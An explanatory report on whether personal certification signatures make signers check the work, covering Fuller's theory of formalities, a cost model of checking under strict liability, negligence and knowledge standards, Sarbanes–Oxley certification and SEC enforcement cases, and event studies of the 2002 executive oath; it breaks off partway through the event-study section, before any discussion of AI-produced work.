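# Do personal certification signatures make signers check the work? Evidence from Sarbanes–Oxley, engineers' seals, physicians' countersignatures and AI-produced work

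## What is a certification signature, and why should it make anyone check?

A certification signature is a named person's signed statement that a piece of work is correct, or that someone has properly checked it, with personal consequences if the statement is false. Suppose an engineer's staff have prepared drawings for a small road bridge. The public authority that ordered the bridge will not accept the drawings until she signs them, and she will be personally answerable if they prove wrong.

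Many laws require signatures of this kind. In the United States, chief executives sign for their companies' accounts under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, engineers for plans, physicians for notes that trainees wrote, and lawyers for the papers they file in court. Often other people did the work, and the signer may not have been able to do all of it herself. The hope is that people who must sign something will examine it first, but they may sign without doing so, which is called rubber-stamping. The signature looks the same either way, so people who rely on the work, such as drivers crossing a bridge, cannot tell from the signature whether the signer checked it.

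### Signatures, countersignatures and seals

People sign documents for different purposes, only some of which involve claiming to have checked anything. *The Signature in Law*, a history and analysis of signatures, distinguishes approving a document and agreeing to be bound by it from acknowledging, verifying or witnessing its contents. A tenant who signs a lease binds himself to pay rent. A clerk who certifies a photocopy as a true copy vouches that it matches the original, but doesn't promise to do what it says. The engineer's signature is closer to the clerk's, since she isn't promising to build a bridge. Hers is a certification signature because it carries a personal penalty.

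The book also describes a protective function. The recipient of a signed document can assume that the signer gave its contents full attention. Rubber-stamping does harm because recipients rely on that assumption. If nobody had signed the drawings, the authority might have hired its own checker, so signing without checking can leave a document less examined than if nobody had signed it.

A countersignature is a signature added to work that someone else has already signed or prepared, such as a senior physician's signature under a resident's note. Whether it vouches for the work itself depends on the rule or custom behind it. A witness to a will, for example, signs only to confirm that the first signature is genuine and voluntary. In some cases, the signers themselves disagree about whether they are vouching for the work.

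A professional seal is the stamp a licensed engineer puts on a document to take professional responsibility for it. Under the Alabama rules compiled by the law firm Baker Donelson, the engineer must also sign the sealed document, certifying that she is competent in the subject and responsible for the work product. She must have been in "responsible charge" of the work, which the Alabama Administrative Code defines as direct control, personal supervision and legal responsibility. She must also have made decisions on technical matters and used her own judgment on every engineering question in the plans. The National Society of Professional Engineers' *Responsible Charge* (2017) similarly describes an engineer who works on the project from conception to completion. Under these definitions, carefully reading finished drawings is not enough to justify a seal.

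### What formalities do

The standard account of why the law requires formalities comes from "Consideration and Form", a 1941 article by the American legal scholar Lon Fuller. It concerns contract law's requirement of consideration, meaning that a promise must be part of an exchange before a court will enforce it. In a passage reprinted in Open Casebook's *Formalism in Our Law of Contracts*, Fuller noted that two common reasons for not enforcing a promise to make a gift concern only how the promise is made. Witnesses may misremember or lie about it, and people often make such promises on impulse. Neither objection applies if the person goes through some ceremony, such as putting the promise under seal.

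Fuller assigned formalities three functions, which he called evidentiary, cautionary and channelling. Kennedy (2000), in *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy*, restates these as providing good evidence of what the parties agreed, making people think before they commit themselves, and drawing a clear line between promises that courts will enforce and promises that they will not. Kidwell (2000), in *Ruminations on Teaching the Statute of Frauds*, uses the old wax seal to show all three at work. People don't absent-mindedly drip hot wax on a contract and press a ring into it, so the mark is strong evidence that the person meant it. The effort of making it gives him time to reconsider, and anyone who knows the custom can see that negotiations have ended and the obligation has begun.

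The effect of a certification signature depends a good deal on whether the signer knows the custom. Fuller compared legal forms to language, saying that both are dangerous to people who have not learned them, in a passage quoted in CALI's *Bargain or Gift?*, a chapter of a free contracts casebook. Kidwell adds that a formal requirement can steer only people who have heard of it, and even they may not follow it. A signer who mistakes a certification line for an acknowledgment of receipt gets no warning from it.

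Two of the functions apply easily to the bridge drawings. The signature is evidence of who took responsibility, so if a beam cracks, nobody has to work out from old e-mails who approved the drawings. It also marks when drafts that the staff could freely revise become drawings that someone is responsible for.

The cautionary function carries over less well to certification signatures. A man who promises his niece a house already knows most of what he needs to decide, so a pause may be enough to save him from a mistake. The engineer cannot find out by pausing whether a junior colleague used the wrong load for the bridge deck. She has to spend hours checking the calculations, and a ceremony can at most remind her that she ought to.

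Ceremonies also lose their effect over time. Kidwell tells a half-invented history of the seal in which one court excuses the lack of a ring because the wax is there, the next accepts a gummed gold sticker instead of wax, another accepts a drawing of a seal, and finally a stationer prints the letters "L.S." (*locus sigilli*, the place of the seal) on a blank form. Each court has a sensible reason, since the parties plainly meant to be bound, but by the end nothing is left to caution anyone. Melvin Eisenberg, whose 1982 article CALI excerpts, thought that few people who make promises have even a vague idea of what those letters mean, if they notice them. In 1930 a federal judge in New York refused to enforce a sealed promise of $1,000 a month, remarking that the seal would have settled the matter a hundred years before.

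Repetition can also weaken a certification signature. In a 1933 passage that Open Casebook also reprints, the legal philosopher Morris Cohen described ceremonies as psychologically habits. He meant this partly as praise, but people perform habits without deliberating. Electronic signing removes the small physical effort of writing a name. The University of Virginia reported seven studies by Eileen Chou in which common electronic signatures carried less symbolic weight than handwritten ones.

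There is also a historical reason to be cautious about Fuller's scheme. In *Gifts, Bargains, and Form*, Baron (1989) studied the origins of the formalities for gifts and wills and found it difficult to connect them with the functions that twentieth-century scholars ascribed to them. She allows that formalities may well perform those functions, but lawmakers do not seem to have adopted them for that reason. Their long survival is therefore only weak evidence that they make people careful, and supporting that claim requires evidence about how people behave.

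### Liability and ceremony

People who defend certification requirements often conflate two claims. One is that signers have a reason to check the work because they are liable for errors they let through. The other is that signing itself makes people more careful, whether or not they face consequences for errors.

If certification improves work only by making the signer liable, a legislature could drop the signature requirement and declare the chief engineer responsible for every drawing that leaves the office. Her incentives would be nearly the same, though a signature would still help a little as evidence, because it makes responsibility harder to deny later. If the act of signing itself improves the work, a signature line should lead to better drawings even where nobody ever sues or prosecutes, and a bored click should help less than a slow signature in ink. Certification laws usually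 introduce the signature and the penalty together, so better work after such a law takes effect does not show which one caused the improvement.

### When a check pays

The liability claim is the easier one to state exactly. Shavell (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Law*, gives the basic reasoning for accidents. Suppose that a precaution costs $500 and lowers the harm for which someone would be liable from $3,000 to $2,000. He saves $1,000 by spending $500, so he will probably take the precaution. For a signer, the precaution is checking the work, and whether it pays depends on five quantities:

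- e, the chance that the document contains a serious error;
- d, the chance that a check finds the error, if there is one;
- p, the chance that someone later traces a missed error to the signer;
- L, the signer's loss when that happens;
- c, the cost of checking, mostly in time.

We assume that the signer corrects any error she finds at no further cost, and that she cares only about how much money she gains or loses on average. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, similarly assumes that the parties are risk-neutral and that the legal system costs nothing to run.

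Under strict liability, the signer is responsible for an error however carefully she checked. If she does not check, her expected loss is e·p·L. If she checks, she spends c and is still responsible for any errors she misses, so her expected loss is c + e·(1 − d)·p·L. Checking therefore lowers her expected loss when e·d·p·L is greater than c.

Under a negligence standard she pays only if she failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a reasonable check is a full defence, which Justia's *Liability Rules in Principle* calls a "safe harbor". If she doesn't check, she again expects to lose e·p·L. If she does, she spends c and owes nothing, even for errors she misses. Checking is therefore worthwhile when e·p·L is greater than c, and this condition no longer depends on d, the quality of the check.

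Under a pure knowledge standard, a court punishes a false signature only if the signer knew it was false. A signer who has not checked the work does not know whether her signature is false. Her expected penalty is zero whether or not she checks, so any check that costs money is a loss to her. Checking may even put her at risk, because if she finds an error and her employer presses her to sign anyway, she now has the knowledge that makes signing punishable.

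The standards can be far apart. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that e is 2%, d is 70%, p is 10%, L is $500,000 and c is $800.

| Standard | Expected penalty, no check | Expected penalty after a check | Gain from checking | Does an $800 check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $1,000 | $300 | $700 | No, by $100 |
| Negligence | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | Yes, by $200 |
| Knowledge | $0 | $0 | $0 | No, by $800 |

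The signer checks only under the negligence standard. Strict liability is harsher on the signer but gives less reason to check, because checking reduces the signer's liability only for the errors it removes. Under negligence, checking also protects the signer from liability for the 30% of errors that it misses.

The result depends on these numbers. Strict liability would also make the signer check if checking cost less than $700 or if p rose above about 11.4%. Under negligence, the incentive to check disappears if p falls below 8%. An authority that wants more checking can therefore raise p, for example with back-checks, which are independent re-examinations of certified work. Under a knowledge standard, back-checks alone would not help, because finding an error does not prove that the signer knew of it.

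A weakness of negligence not shown in the table is that the signer gains nothing from a more effective check. Because d has dropped out, a check that finds 5% of errors benefits her as much as one that finds 70%, provided that a court would call both reasonable. She will tend to buy the cheapest check that a court would accept, which may be a $50 checklist. Under strict liability, raising d from 70% to 90% would save her another $200 per document, whereas under negligence it would save her nothing.

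Negligence and strict liability also differ in how they affect the number of documents signed. Justia notes that standards of care typically give people no reason to limit how much they do. An engineer who spends $800 checking each set of drawings meets the negligence standard whether she seals ten sets a year or a thousand. Under strict liability, each set she seals without checking carries an expected loss of $1,000, so she has a reason to charge more, sign less or demand cleaner work from her staff. If her staff halve the error rate, she saves $500 per set. Strict liability can therefore reduce errors even if the signer does no more checking.

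Any of these incentives can differ from what a check is worth to everyone else. Suppose a serious error in the drawings would cost the public $5 million. Checking one document then prevents an expected $70,000 of harm, far more than the $800 the check costs. But the check is worth only $700 to the engineer under strict liability, because a serious error would give her a one-in-ten chance of losing $500,000, so she might skip it even if she is diligent and honest.

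### Deliberate ignorance

If signers are liable only for what they know, those who don't look have an advantage, and courts have long tried to limit it. An early American example is the U.S. Supreme Court case *Spurr v. United States* (1899). Spurr, the president of a Nashville bank, had certified four cheques totalling $95,641.95 from a firm of cotton dealers whose account was overdrawn. A trial court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison under a statute that made such a certification a crime only if it was wilful.

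Spurr's defence was that he had asked the cashier each time, or the exchange clerk if the cashier was out, and was always told that the money was there. Some evidence suggested that the cashier had misrepresented the account to him and to the directors. The Court held that Spurr was entitled to the full benefit of this defence, and that the trial judge had erred by not properly explaining "wilful" to the jury. But it said that a jury may presume evil design if an officer "purposely keeps himself in ignorance" of whether the money is there, or is grossly indifferent to his duty to find out.

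The cashier's spoken assurance to Spurr resembles a sub-certification, a signed assurance that a subordinate gives a senior signer. Under a knowledge standard, such an assurance can protect the senior signer even when it is false, if she honestly believes it.

The Supreme Court narrowed what counts as deliberate ignorance in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied a French company's deep fryer. It then hired a lawyer to study whether it could lawfully sell the fryer, without telling him it was a copy. The lawyer failed to find the French company's patent and wrote a letter saying that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. He may have been honest, but the letter was worth little because his client had withheld the fact he most needed.

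The Court set out two requirements for wilful blindness. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Recklessness (knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk) and negligence (failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed) are not enough. Pentalpha met both requirements, in part because of what it had kept from its lawyer.

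This test barely changes the knowledge row of the table. At an error rate of 2%, the engineer does not believe that a serious error is highly probable, and leaving drawings unread is arguably not a deliberate action to avoid learning something, so her gain from checking stays at $0. Suppose a colleague then warns her that the load figures seem to come from a different bridge, and she now puts the chance of a serious error at 60%. If she deliberately avoids finding out, and a court would treat that as knowledge, her expected loss is $30,000, while a check costs $800. The doctrine therefore gives her a strong reason to follow up a warning but almost no reason to look for one. *Spurr*'s phrase about gross indifference might also cover an officer who never looks at anything, but *Global-Tech* rejected "deliberate indifference" to a known risk as too weak a test.

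### What the formula leaves out

Professional pride is the most obvious omission. Plenty of engineers check drawings because they would be ashamed not to, and in the strict liability example, the signer would check if avoiding that shame were worth a little more than $100 to her. Reputation is another reason to check, since a signer may lose clients or her licence if an error is traced to her. Under strict liability, about $72,000 of such losses on top of the $500,000 in damages would be enough to make the check worthwhile.

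Insurance weakens the incentive to check. If an insurer covers 90% of the loss, the gain from checking falls to $70 under strict liability and $100 under negligence, and the engineer no longer checks under either rule. An insurer can restore some of the incentive by raising premiums after a claim or by requiring checks, though it would need a way to verify that the checks took place.

The formula also assumes that the signer can act on what she finds. An employee who would lose her job by refusing to sign may prefer not to know about errors. If she could get only half of the errors she finds corrected and had to sign anyway, her gain under strict liability would drop from $700 to $350.

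A useful check also requires a signer who is competent to judge the work. If she does not understand the calculations, her d is close to zero however long she studies them. Strict liability then gives her no reason to check, though it does give her a reason to decline the job or pay someone who understands it. Under a negligence rule, she may spend the $800 on a check that satisfies a lenient court but finds nothing. Alabama tries to address this problem by requiring the engineer to certify her own competence along with the drawings, but she judges that competence herself when she signs.

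## What do chief executives and finance chiefs certify under Sarbanes–Oxley, and who has been punished?

Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a company's chief executive and chief financial officer must both sign for its accounts if it reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates American securities markets. In a large company, hundreds of people record the sales and costs, a controller's department combines them, and an outside auditor examines the result, so the two officers are signing for work they could not redo themselves.

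Sarbanes–Oxley became law on 30 July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Enron, an energy trader, had filed for bankruptcy the previous December, and its former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, had told Congress he believed the company was sound when he left. WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted in June 2002 that it had recorded about $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments. That month the SEC ordered the heads of 947 companies with annual revenue of at least $1.2 billion to certify under oath that their latest annual reports were accurate (Journal of Accountancy, 2002). The Act made certification permanent and extended it to smaller companies. The SEC's *Final Rule* put the requirement into effect within 30 days of the Act becoming law.

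### What the officers state

Section 302 of the Act lists six statements that must accompany each annual and quarterly report. The table condenses the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*.

| Clause | What the officer states | What makes it true or false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She has reviewed the report. | What she did |
| 2 | As far as she knows, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission. | What she knows |
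| 3 | As far as she knows, the accounts fairly present the company's finances in all material respects. | What she knows |
| 4 | She is responsible for internal controls, has designed them so that material information reaches her, has evaluated them within the past 90 days and has reported her conclusions. | What she did |
| 5 | She has told the auditors and the board's audit committee about all significant weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by employees with a significant role in them. | What she told them |
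| 6 | The report indicates whether the controls changed significantly after she evaluated them. | What the report contains |

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, but clause 5 requires the officer to disclose fraud "whether or not material". Internal controls are the procedures that keep a company's records accurate, such as a rule that the person who orders goods may not also approve the payment for them. The SEC has since replaced the 90-day window with an evaluation as of the end of the reporting period.

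Each officer must sign separately, and neither may alter the wording "in any respect", according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney's *Sarbanes-Oxley Update* (2002). A finance chief therefore cannot add that she is relying on her staff. But the statute does not define "reviewed". FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a guide for companies, advises officers to read and understand the whole filing and be able to explain why they believe each statement in it. This is a lawyer's advice on signing safely, and a court might accept less.

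Clauses 2 and 3 have the weakness of any standard based on what the signer knows, because a finance chief who never opens the report may still be able to sign them truthfully.

It is harder for her to claim ignorance about the clauses that describe her own conduct. She may not know whether the revenue figure is right, but she knows whether she read the report and whether she evaluated the controls. If she did neither, she knows that clauses 1 and 4 are false, because they state that she did both.

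Clause 4 also indirectly strengthens clauses 2 and 3, which an officer certifies based on her knowledge. The system she has to set up to bring her material information will sometimes bring her bad news. Once a warning about revenue has reached her, she can no longer sign clauses 2 and 3 in ignorance of the problem.

The SEC (2014) relied on these clauses in a case involving QSGI, a small Florida computer-equipment company. It alleged that the annual report for 2008 described the chief executive, Marc Sherman, as having taken part in an assessment of the controls when he had not. At the company's Minnesota operation, staff often removed goods from inventory without recording it, and when they did fill in the paperwork, the accounts department often failed to process it. Sherman and the finance chief, Edward Cummings, had certified that they had told the auditors about all significant weaknesses.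 According to the SEC, they had withheld these weaknesses, and had also concealed a practice of booking inventory and customer debts up to a week early so that QSGI could borrow more. Cummings settled without admitting the findings, paid $23,000 and accepted a five-year bar from serving as an officer or director of a public company. Sherman contested the charges.

The system clauses don't guarantee a good check, though. An officer can hold a short meeting, tick off a list of controls and truthfully say she evaluated them. She has shown that a process took place, which is much easier than showing that the accounts are right.

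### The criminal provision

Section 906 requires a second, shorter statement from the same two officers. They certify that the report fully complies with the securities laws and fairly presents the company's finances. They do not have to certify that they reviewed anything or tested any controls, and the statement does not include the qualifier "based on the officer's knowledge".

Under the U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2015), an officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the statute's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If she does so wilfully, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million. Both offences require this knowledge, and the statute doesn't explain what wilfulness adds.

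So the provision that carries prison terms gives an officer the least reason to check the work. An early law-review comment, *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, argued for making executive recklessness a crime, but Congress has not done so. A prosecutor can still argue wilful blindness, but must prove more than that the officer never read what she signed.

Lawyers disagree about what state of mind section 302 requires in SEC civil cases. The law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn reads it as implying strict liability (*SOX 302 Certifications*, 2020). Marc and A.B. Steinberg, whose study of enforcement appears below, think it covers negligent as well as intentional conduct. Both readings are somewhat awkward for clauses 2 and 3, which refer only to what the officer knows. They fit the other clauses better, since an officer who certifies without having evaluated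 the controls has made a false statement whatever she believed about the accounts.

### Sub-certifications

Most large companies responded to section 302 by asking lower-level managers to sign too. Before the chief executive signs, division heads and their controllers sign statements that their own figures are right and that they have reported any problems. Those managers may also collect signatures from plants and subsidiaries. Clause 4 gives companies a reason to do something like this, since it refers to information that "others within those entities" make known to the officers.

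There is a good argument that sub-certification assigns the checking to people who can do it. A finance chief can't tell from a company-wide revenue figure that one warehouse shipped goods before the customer wanted them. The controller at that warehouse can find out in an afternoon by comparing the shipping records with the orders, and having to sign for his own figures gives him a reason to look.

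The same chain of signatures can also leave the work unchecked. The warehouse controller may assume that head office will catch anything serious, while head office assumes that he has already looked. The chief executive, given a folder of assurances, may see no reason to ask questions. If the figures prove false, each signer can say they relied on the signature below. Companies don't normally publish their sub-certifications, so outsiders have little way to tell how often this happens.

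A subordinate's assurance is not a complete defence for a chief executive. In an SEC case from the law's first two years, a chief executive had relied on the word of a 27-year-old executive vice president, whose job included working with the auditors and reviewing filings before the certifying officers saw them. A lawyer who commented on the case concluded that a chief executive needs more than an unsupported assurance.

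The federal district court in Washington, D.C., dealt with the question more fully in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Hutchison* (August 2026). Brian Hutchison ran RTI Surgical, which made surgical implants. The company regularly met its quarterly revenue targets by "pulling forward" orders, shipping them in an earlier quarter than planned. It sometimes shipped orders early without the customer's consent, and Hutchison knew that accounting rules did not allow the company to count those shipments as revenue.

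In March 2016, RTI sent its customer Synthes about $1.6 million of products due in April and May. Synthes complained that it had nowhere to put them and talked of returning them. RTI offered a discount, got no answer, and closed its books for the quarter with the revenue included. It reported revenue of $67.4 million against a forecast of $65–66 million. Hutchison knew about the dispute and certified all of the company's filings in the six quarters at issue.

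Hutchison argued that he had relied on qualified accountants, including the finance chief, the controller and the outside auditor, Deloitte. The judge answered that even if such a defence exists, it applies only when the officer has told those advisers everything. Hutchison had not told the controller, the audit committee or Deloitte about the early shipments, so he could not rely on their failure to object. He also could not plead inexperience, because he had spent twenty years in management and finance, including time as an internal auditor, before becoming chief executive.

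The judge treated a separate $7.2 million sale differently. Hutchison had given the board its details and had asked the finance chief whether the company needed to disclose it separately. The finance chief replied that he "knew for sure" it did not. The judge held that a jury could find that Hutchison honestly believed this, and left the issue for trial. On this reasoning, a subordinate's assurance can protect an officer who asked a real question and shared the facts, but it offers little protection to one who withheld awkward facts.

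### Section 11 and the WorldCom directors

An older law, the Securities Act of 1933, requires more of its signers. A company selling new securities to the public must file a registration statement describing its business and finances. Under section 11 of the Act, investors who bought the securities can sue if the statement contained a material falsehood. The company is liable even if it took every care. The officers and directors who signed can escape liability by proving that they made a reasonable investigation and reasonably believed the statement was true. The standard is the care a prudent person would take in managing her own property.

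Section 11 is close to the negligence standard, except that the signer has to prove she was careful. Ignorance doesn't help her, because a signer who looked at nothing can't show that she investigated.

*Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968) shows how strict liability for a false registration statement can be. BarChris, which built bowling alleys, sold bonds to the public with a registration statement that overstated its orders and profits. Auslander, a banker and outside director, had joined the board only about a month before the sale. He had asked other banks about the company and received good reports, and its officers had reassured him about its condition. The court held him liable because this was not an investigation and being new to the board was no excuse. It also held two of the company's founders liable, although they had little education and may not have understood the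 document.

Signers face a lower legal standard for parts of the document that an expert has certified, mainly the audited accounts. A director is not liable for those parts if he believed the figures and had no reasonable ground to doubt them. Auslander avoided liability for the audited figures on this basis. But a director who has seen a warning sign cannot rely on the auditor's certification, which was the problem for the people who had signed for WorldCom.

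WorldCom sold about $17 billion of bonds in 2000 and 2001. Its directors signed the registration statements, which relied on false accounts. Arthur Andersen had audited the annual figures, but in a 2004 ruling about the banks that sold the bonds, the trial judge held that an audit does not excuse signers and sellers who ignore red flags. One possible red flag was that WorldCom spent a much smaller share of its revenue than its rivals did on renting other companies' lines.

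In 2005, twelve former directors settled for $60.75 million. Insurers paid $36 million, and the directors paid the other $24.75 million themselves, an average of about $2 million each. The lead plaintiff, New York State's pension fund, had insisted on personal payments as a deterrent. Under an earlier version of the deal, ten of the directors would have given up about a fifth of their combined net worth, not counting their main homes and pensions.

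The directors settled, so no court decided whether they had investigated reasonably. Unlike section 906, section 11 did not require proof that the directors knew about the fraud, and several of them lost a substantial part of their savings. That outcome required unusual circumstances: the company was bankrupt, the losses far exceeded the insurance, and the plaintiff cared about making individuals pay.

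### Insurance, indemnity and clawback

Directors and officers seldom pay from their own pockets, because their companies usually agree to pay for them. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets a company indemnify an officer against legal costs, and often against settlements, if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was serving the company's interests. Companies also buy directors' and officers' insurance. One part of a typical policy reimburses the company for what it has paid on an officer's behalf, and another pays the officer directly when the company can't, for instance in bankruptcy.

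These policies generally exclude deliberate fraud, but often only once a final judgment has established the fraud. An officer who settles before trial may therefore keep her coverage, which is one reason so many cases settle. But under the SEC's standard settlement terms, she cannot recover a civil penalty from her insurer or her company. In the QSGI case, a $23,000 penalty paid personally may have hurt Cummings more than a far larger settlement paid by an insurer.

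Under Delaware law, an officer who was merely careless is also unlikely to be liable to her own company, because an officer breaches the duty of care only through misconduct at least as bad as gross negligence (Schreiber, Karron and Puri 2010, *Directors' and Officers' Liability Developments in 2009*).

If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, Section 304 of Sarbanes–Oxley requires the chief executive and finance chief to repay any bonus and share-based pay from the 12 months after the false report came out. They must also repay any profit from selling the company's shares in that period. In 2010 a federal appeals court in New York refused to let a company cover these repayments, known as clawbacks, for its officers.

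The statute does not specify whose misconduct can trigger a clawback. In 2009 the SEC sued Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, for more than $4 million without accusing him of any part in the company's fraud. He later agreed to repay $2.8 million. Officers are strictly liable under this provision, but it applies only when someone has committed misconduct and the company has restated its accounts.

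### The enforcement record

Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, an Alabama chain of rehabilitation hospitals, was the first chief executive charged under section 906. The company had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part and testified that Scrushy had known about the fraud. His lawyers argued that the finance chiefs had deceived him and were lying in the hope of lighter sentences. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts, including false certification.

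The verdict exposed a difficulty with punishing only executives who knew their certification was false. The people best placed to prove what a chief executive knew are often those who committed the fraud, and he can say that they fooled him too. But one verdict can't establish that the law is too weak, since jurors may have distrusted witnesses who had made deals with the prosecution. In 2009 an Alabama judge, deciding a shareholders' civil suit without a jury and under a lower standard of proof, ordered Scrushy to pay about $2.9 billion. HealthSouth also shows that sub-certification gives no protection when the finance staff who would sign are running the fraud.

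For years it was unclear whether the SEC could bring a civil case against an officer for signing a false certificate, or only for failing to sign one. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided the question in a case against the chief executive and finance chief of Basin Water, a Californian maker of water-treatment systems. According to Justia's summary of *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), the court held that the SEC can sue over false certificates as well as missing ones, and that officers must repay their bonuses under section 304 even if the misconduct was someone else's. The court set aside the trial judge's ruling for the two men and sent the case back for a jury trial.

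The SEC has made little use of this power. Steinberg and Steinberg (2025) examined more than two decades of its enforcement of the certification rule in *Unflexed Muscle* and called action against officers of S&P 500 companies "nearly nonexistent". According to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions from 2020 to 2024 alleging that a chief executive or finance chief had broken the rule. It had never brought a case solely about a negligent certification, and apparently only one solely about a knowingly false one. Nearly all the certification charges accompanied claims of fraud, and most of the officers charged worked at small companies.

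The SEC filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2023 and 583 in fiscal 2024. Even if every certification case from the five years had fallen in those two, they would have made up less than 2% of the total. That percentage somewhat understates how actively the SEC enforces certification, because many of its actions concern brokers, investment advisers and others who sign no such certificate. Carter Ledyard & Milburn similarly found that, over an earlier five-year period, the SEC rarely pursued section 302 violations without some underlying fraud or serious accounting irregularity.

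Steinberg and Steinberg think the SEC deliberately brought few cases and so failed to carry out what Congress intended. They may be right, but a count of cases can't show how many false certificates the SEC passed over. There could also be few cases because few officers sign falsely. The cases may also be concentrated among small companies because those companies tend to have weaker controls, or because their chief executives work closer to the books, which makes it easier to prove what they knew. Whatever the reason, a finance chief at a large company who signs carelessly has had almost no chance of facing a certification charge unless the SEC also suspects fraud.

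Two rulings from 2026 show that certification charges depend closely on the other charges in a case. In the Hutchison case, the judge first found that the chief executive was at least "extremely reckless" in misleading investors, then concluded in a short passage that the certificates were false too. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for August 2026* (2026) reports that the SEC also won its claim under section 304. RTI and its finance chief had settled in 2022. The judgment against Hutchison came ten years after the last of the early shipments, a long delay if the penalty is to influence how anyone signs.

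The SEC lost the other ruling, in its fraud and certification case against Charles Jones, the former chief executive of the electricity company FirstEnergy. The case concerned about $60 million the company paid to a group controlled by a powerful Ohio politician. According to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for June 2026* (2026), a federal judge dismissed the whole case on 27 June. He found that Jones's claims that the company had acted "ethically" and "properly" were too vague to count as fraud, and that the law did not require FirstEnergy to disclose the payments. Jones still faces separate criminal charges over the alleged bribery.

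The SEC may now be paying more attention to company accounts. In August 2026 it set up a Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit, which the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2026) called a significant step in making accounting fraud and auditor misconduct an enforcement priority. But the SEC's overall caseload has fallen. The SEC (2026) reported 348 enforcement actions for the fiscal year that ended in September, of which 235 were new cases rather than follow-ups to earlier convictions or orders. Two-thirds of the new cases named at least one individual.

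## Did executive certification make company accounts more reliable?

Certification could have worked even though the SEC has brought few cases to enforce it. A finance chief may overestimate the risk of prosecution, or she may read a report more carefully because she has to sign it. Researchers have looked for an effect in share prices, reported profits, and who finds the faults in companies' internal controls.

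### The oath of August 2002

The closest thing to a clean test of executive certification comes from June 2002, when the SEC's Order 4-460 required sworn statements from the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies. The SEC chose the companies by revenue, so slightly smaller ones could serve as a comparison. Most of the 947 had to file by 14 August.

The oath was limited to what the officer knew. In the SEC's *Statement Under Oath of Principal Executive Officer and Principal Financial Officer* (2002), the officer swears that "to the best of my knowledge", based on a review of the company's reports, they contain no untrue statement of a material fact. The SEC's *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements* let an officer who could not swear to this explain under oath what was wrong. The SEC estimated that the average response would take about 25 hours. That is enough time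 to read the reports and question the people who wrote them, but far too little to redo the accounts of a company with more than a billion dollars in revenue.

The SEC (2002) found that officers at all but 16 of the 691 companies with the August deadline had certified their accounts under oath. *SEC's not-so-sweet 16* (CNN/Money, 2002) reported that many of the 16, including Enron and WorldCom, already had widely known accounting problems, and that a handful of companies, such as the lender Household International, restated their results because of the certification process. Those restatements are the most direct sign that the oath led someone to recheck the accounts, though that person may have been an auditor rather than an executive.

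The SEC's *Commission Action Seeks Injunction, Money Penalties, Officer and Director Bar* sets out its allegations against HealthSouth and its chief executive, Richard Scrushy, whom a jury later acquitted. In mid-2002, according to the SEC, Scrushy and other senior officers discussed the scheme to inflate profits because they were worried about having to certify the accounts under oath. On 14 August he and the finance chief still swore to the 2001 annual report, which the SEC says overstated pre-tax earnings by at least 4,700%.

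### How investors reacted

If investors had doubted a company's accounts and the oath reassured them, its share price should have risen when its officers certified. An event study tests for this by comparing a share's movement with its usual relationship to the market:

abnormal return = R − (a + b·M)

R is the share's return that day, M is the market's return, and the researcher estimates a and b from an earlier period. If a share normally matches the market but rises 1.8% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is 0.8 percentage points, or 80 basis points.

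Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2002), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied 688 companies with the August deadline. They found no significant abnormal returns, whether or not a company certified, and no significant change in trading volume or volatility. They called certification a "non-event". Haslem's explanation, in Yeager's *FSU researcher*, a university news item, was that investors had already worked out which companies were good and bad.

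Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied only banks, whose loans are hard for outsiders to value. All 40 banks in her sample certified. A bank's shares gained 20 to 30 basis points on average on the day it certified, too little to distinguish from chance. But the first two banks to certify, on 31 July, gained 220 to 245 basis points, and banks that had not yet certified gained 45 to 75 on the same day. Hirtle reasoned that investors took the first two certifications as good news about the rest. The gains on 31 July and on each bank's own certification day added up to 85 to 100 basis points, or $85–100 million for a bank worth $10 billion.

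This total depends heavily on a single day, 31 July, the day after Sarbanes–Oxley became law, so the Act could have caused the gains instead of the order. Hirtle's comparison with the next 25 largest banks is good evidence against that. The Act applied to those banks but the order didn't, and they had no significant abnormal returns on 31 July or when the larger banks certified. The gains were also larger at banks with more business and commercial property loans, and at banks whose credit ratings differed between the two main agencies. Investors seem to have valued the oath most at banks whose finances were hardest to judge from outside.

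She also found that analysts' forecasts of the larger banks' profits moved closer together over the following year, compared with forecasts for the smaller banks. That is weaker evidence that certification had an effect, because from the end of August 2002 the SEC required the smaller banks to certify too.

Griffin and Lont (2003), in *Taking the Oath*, measured how far share prices moved in either direction at 645 of the companies, and compared this with the same companies' movements in earlier years. Prices moved more than usual around the date of the order, the passage of Sarbanes–Oxley, and certifications filed on 14 August, but not around certifications filed on other days. When they also removed movements common to each industry, the effect on 14 August fell by more than a quarter and became only marginally significant.

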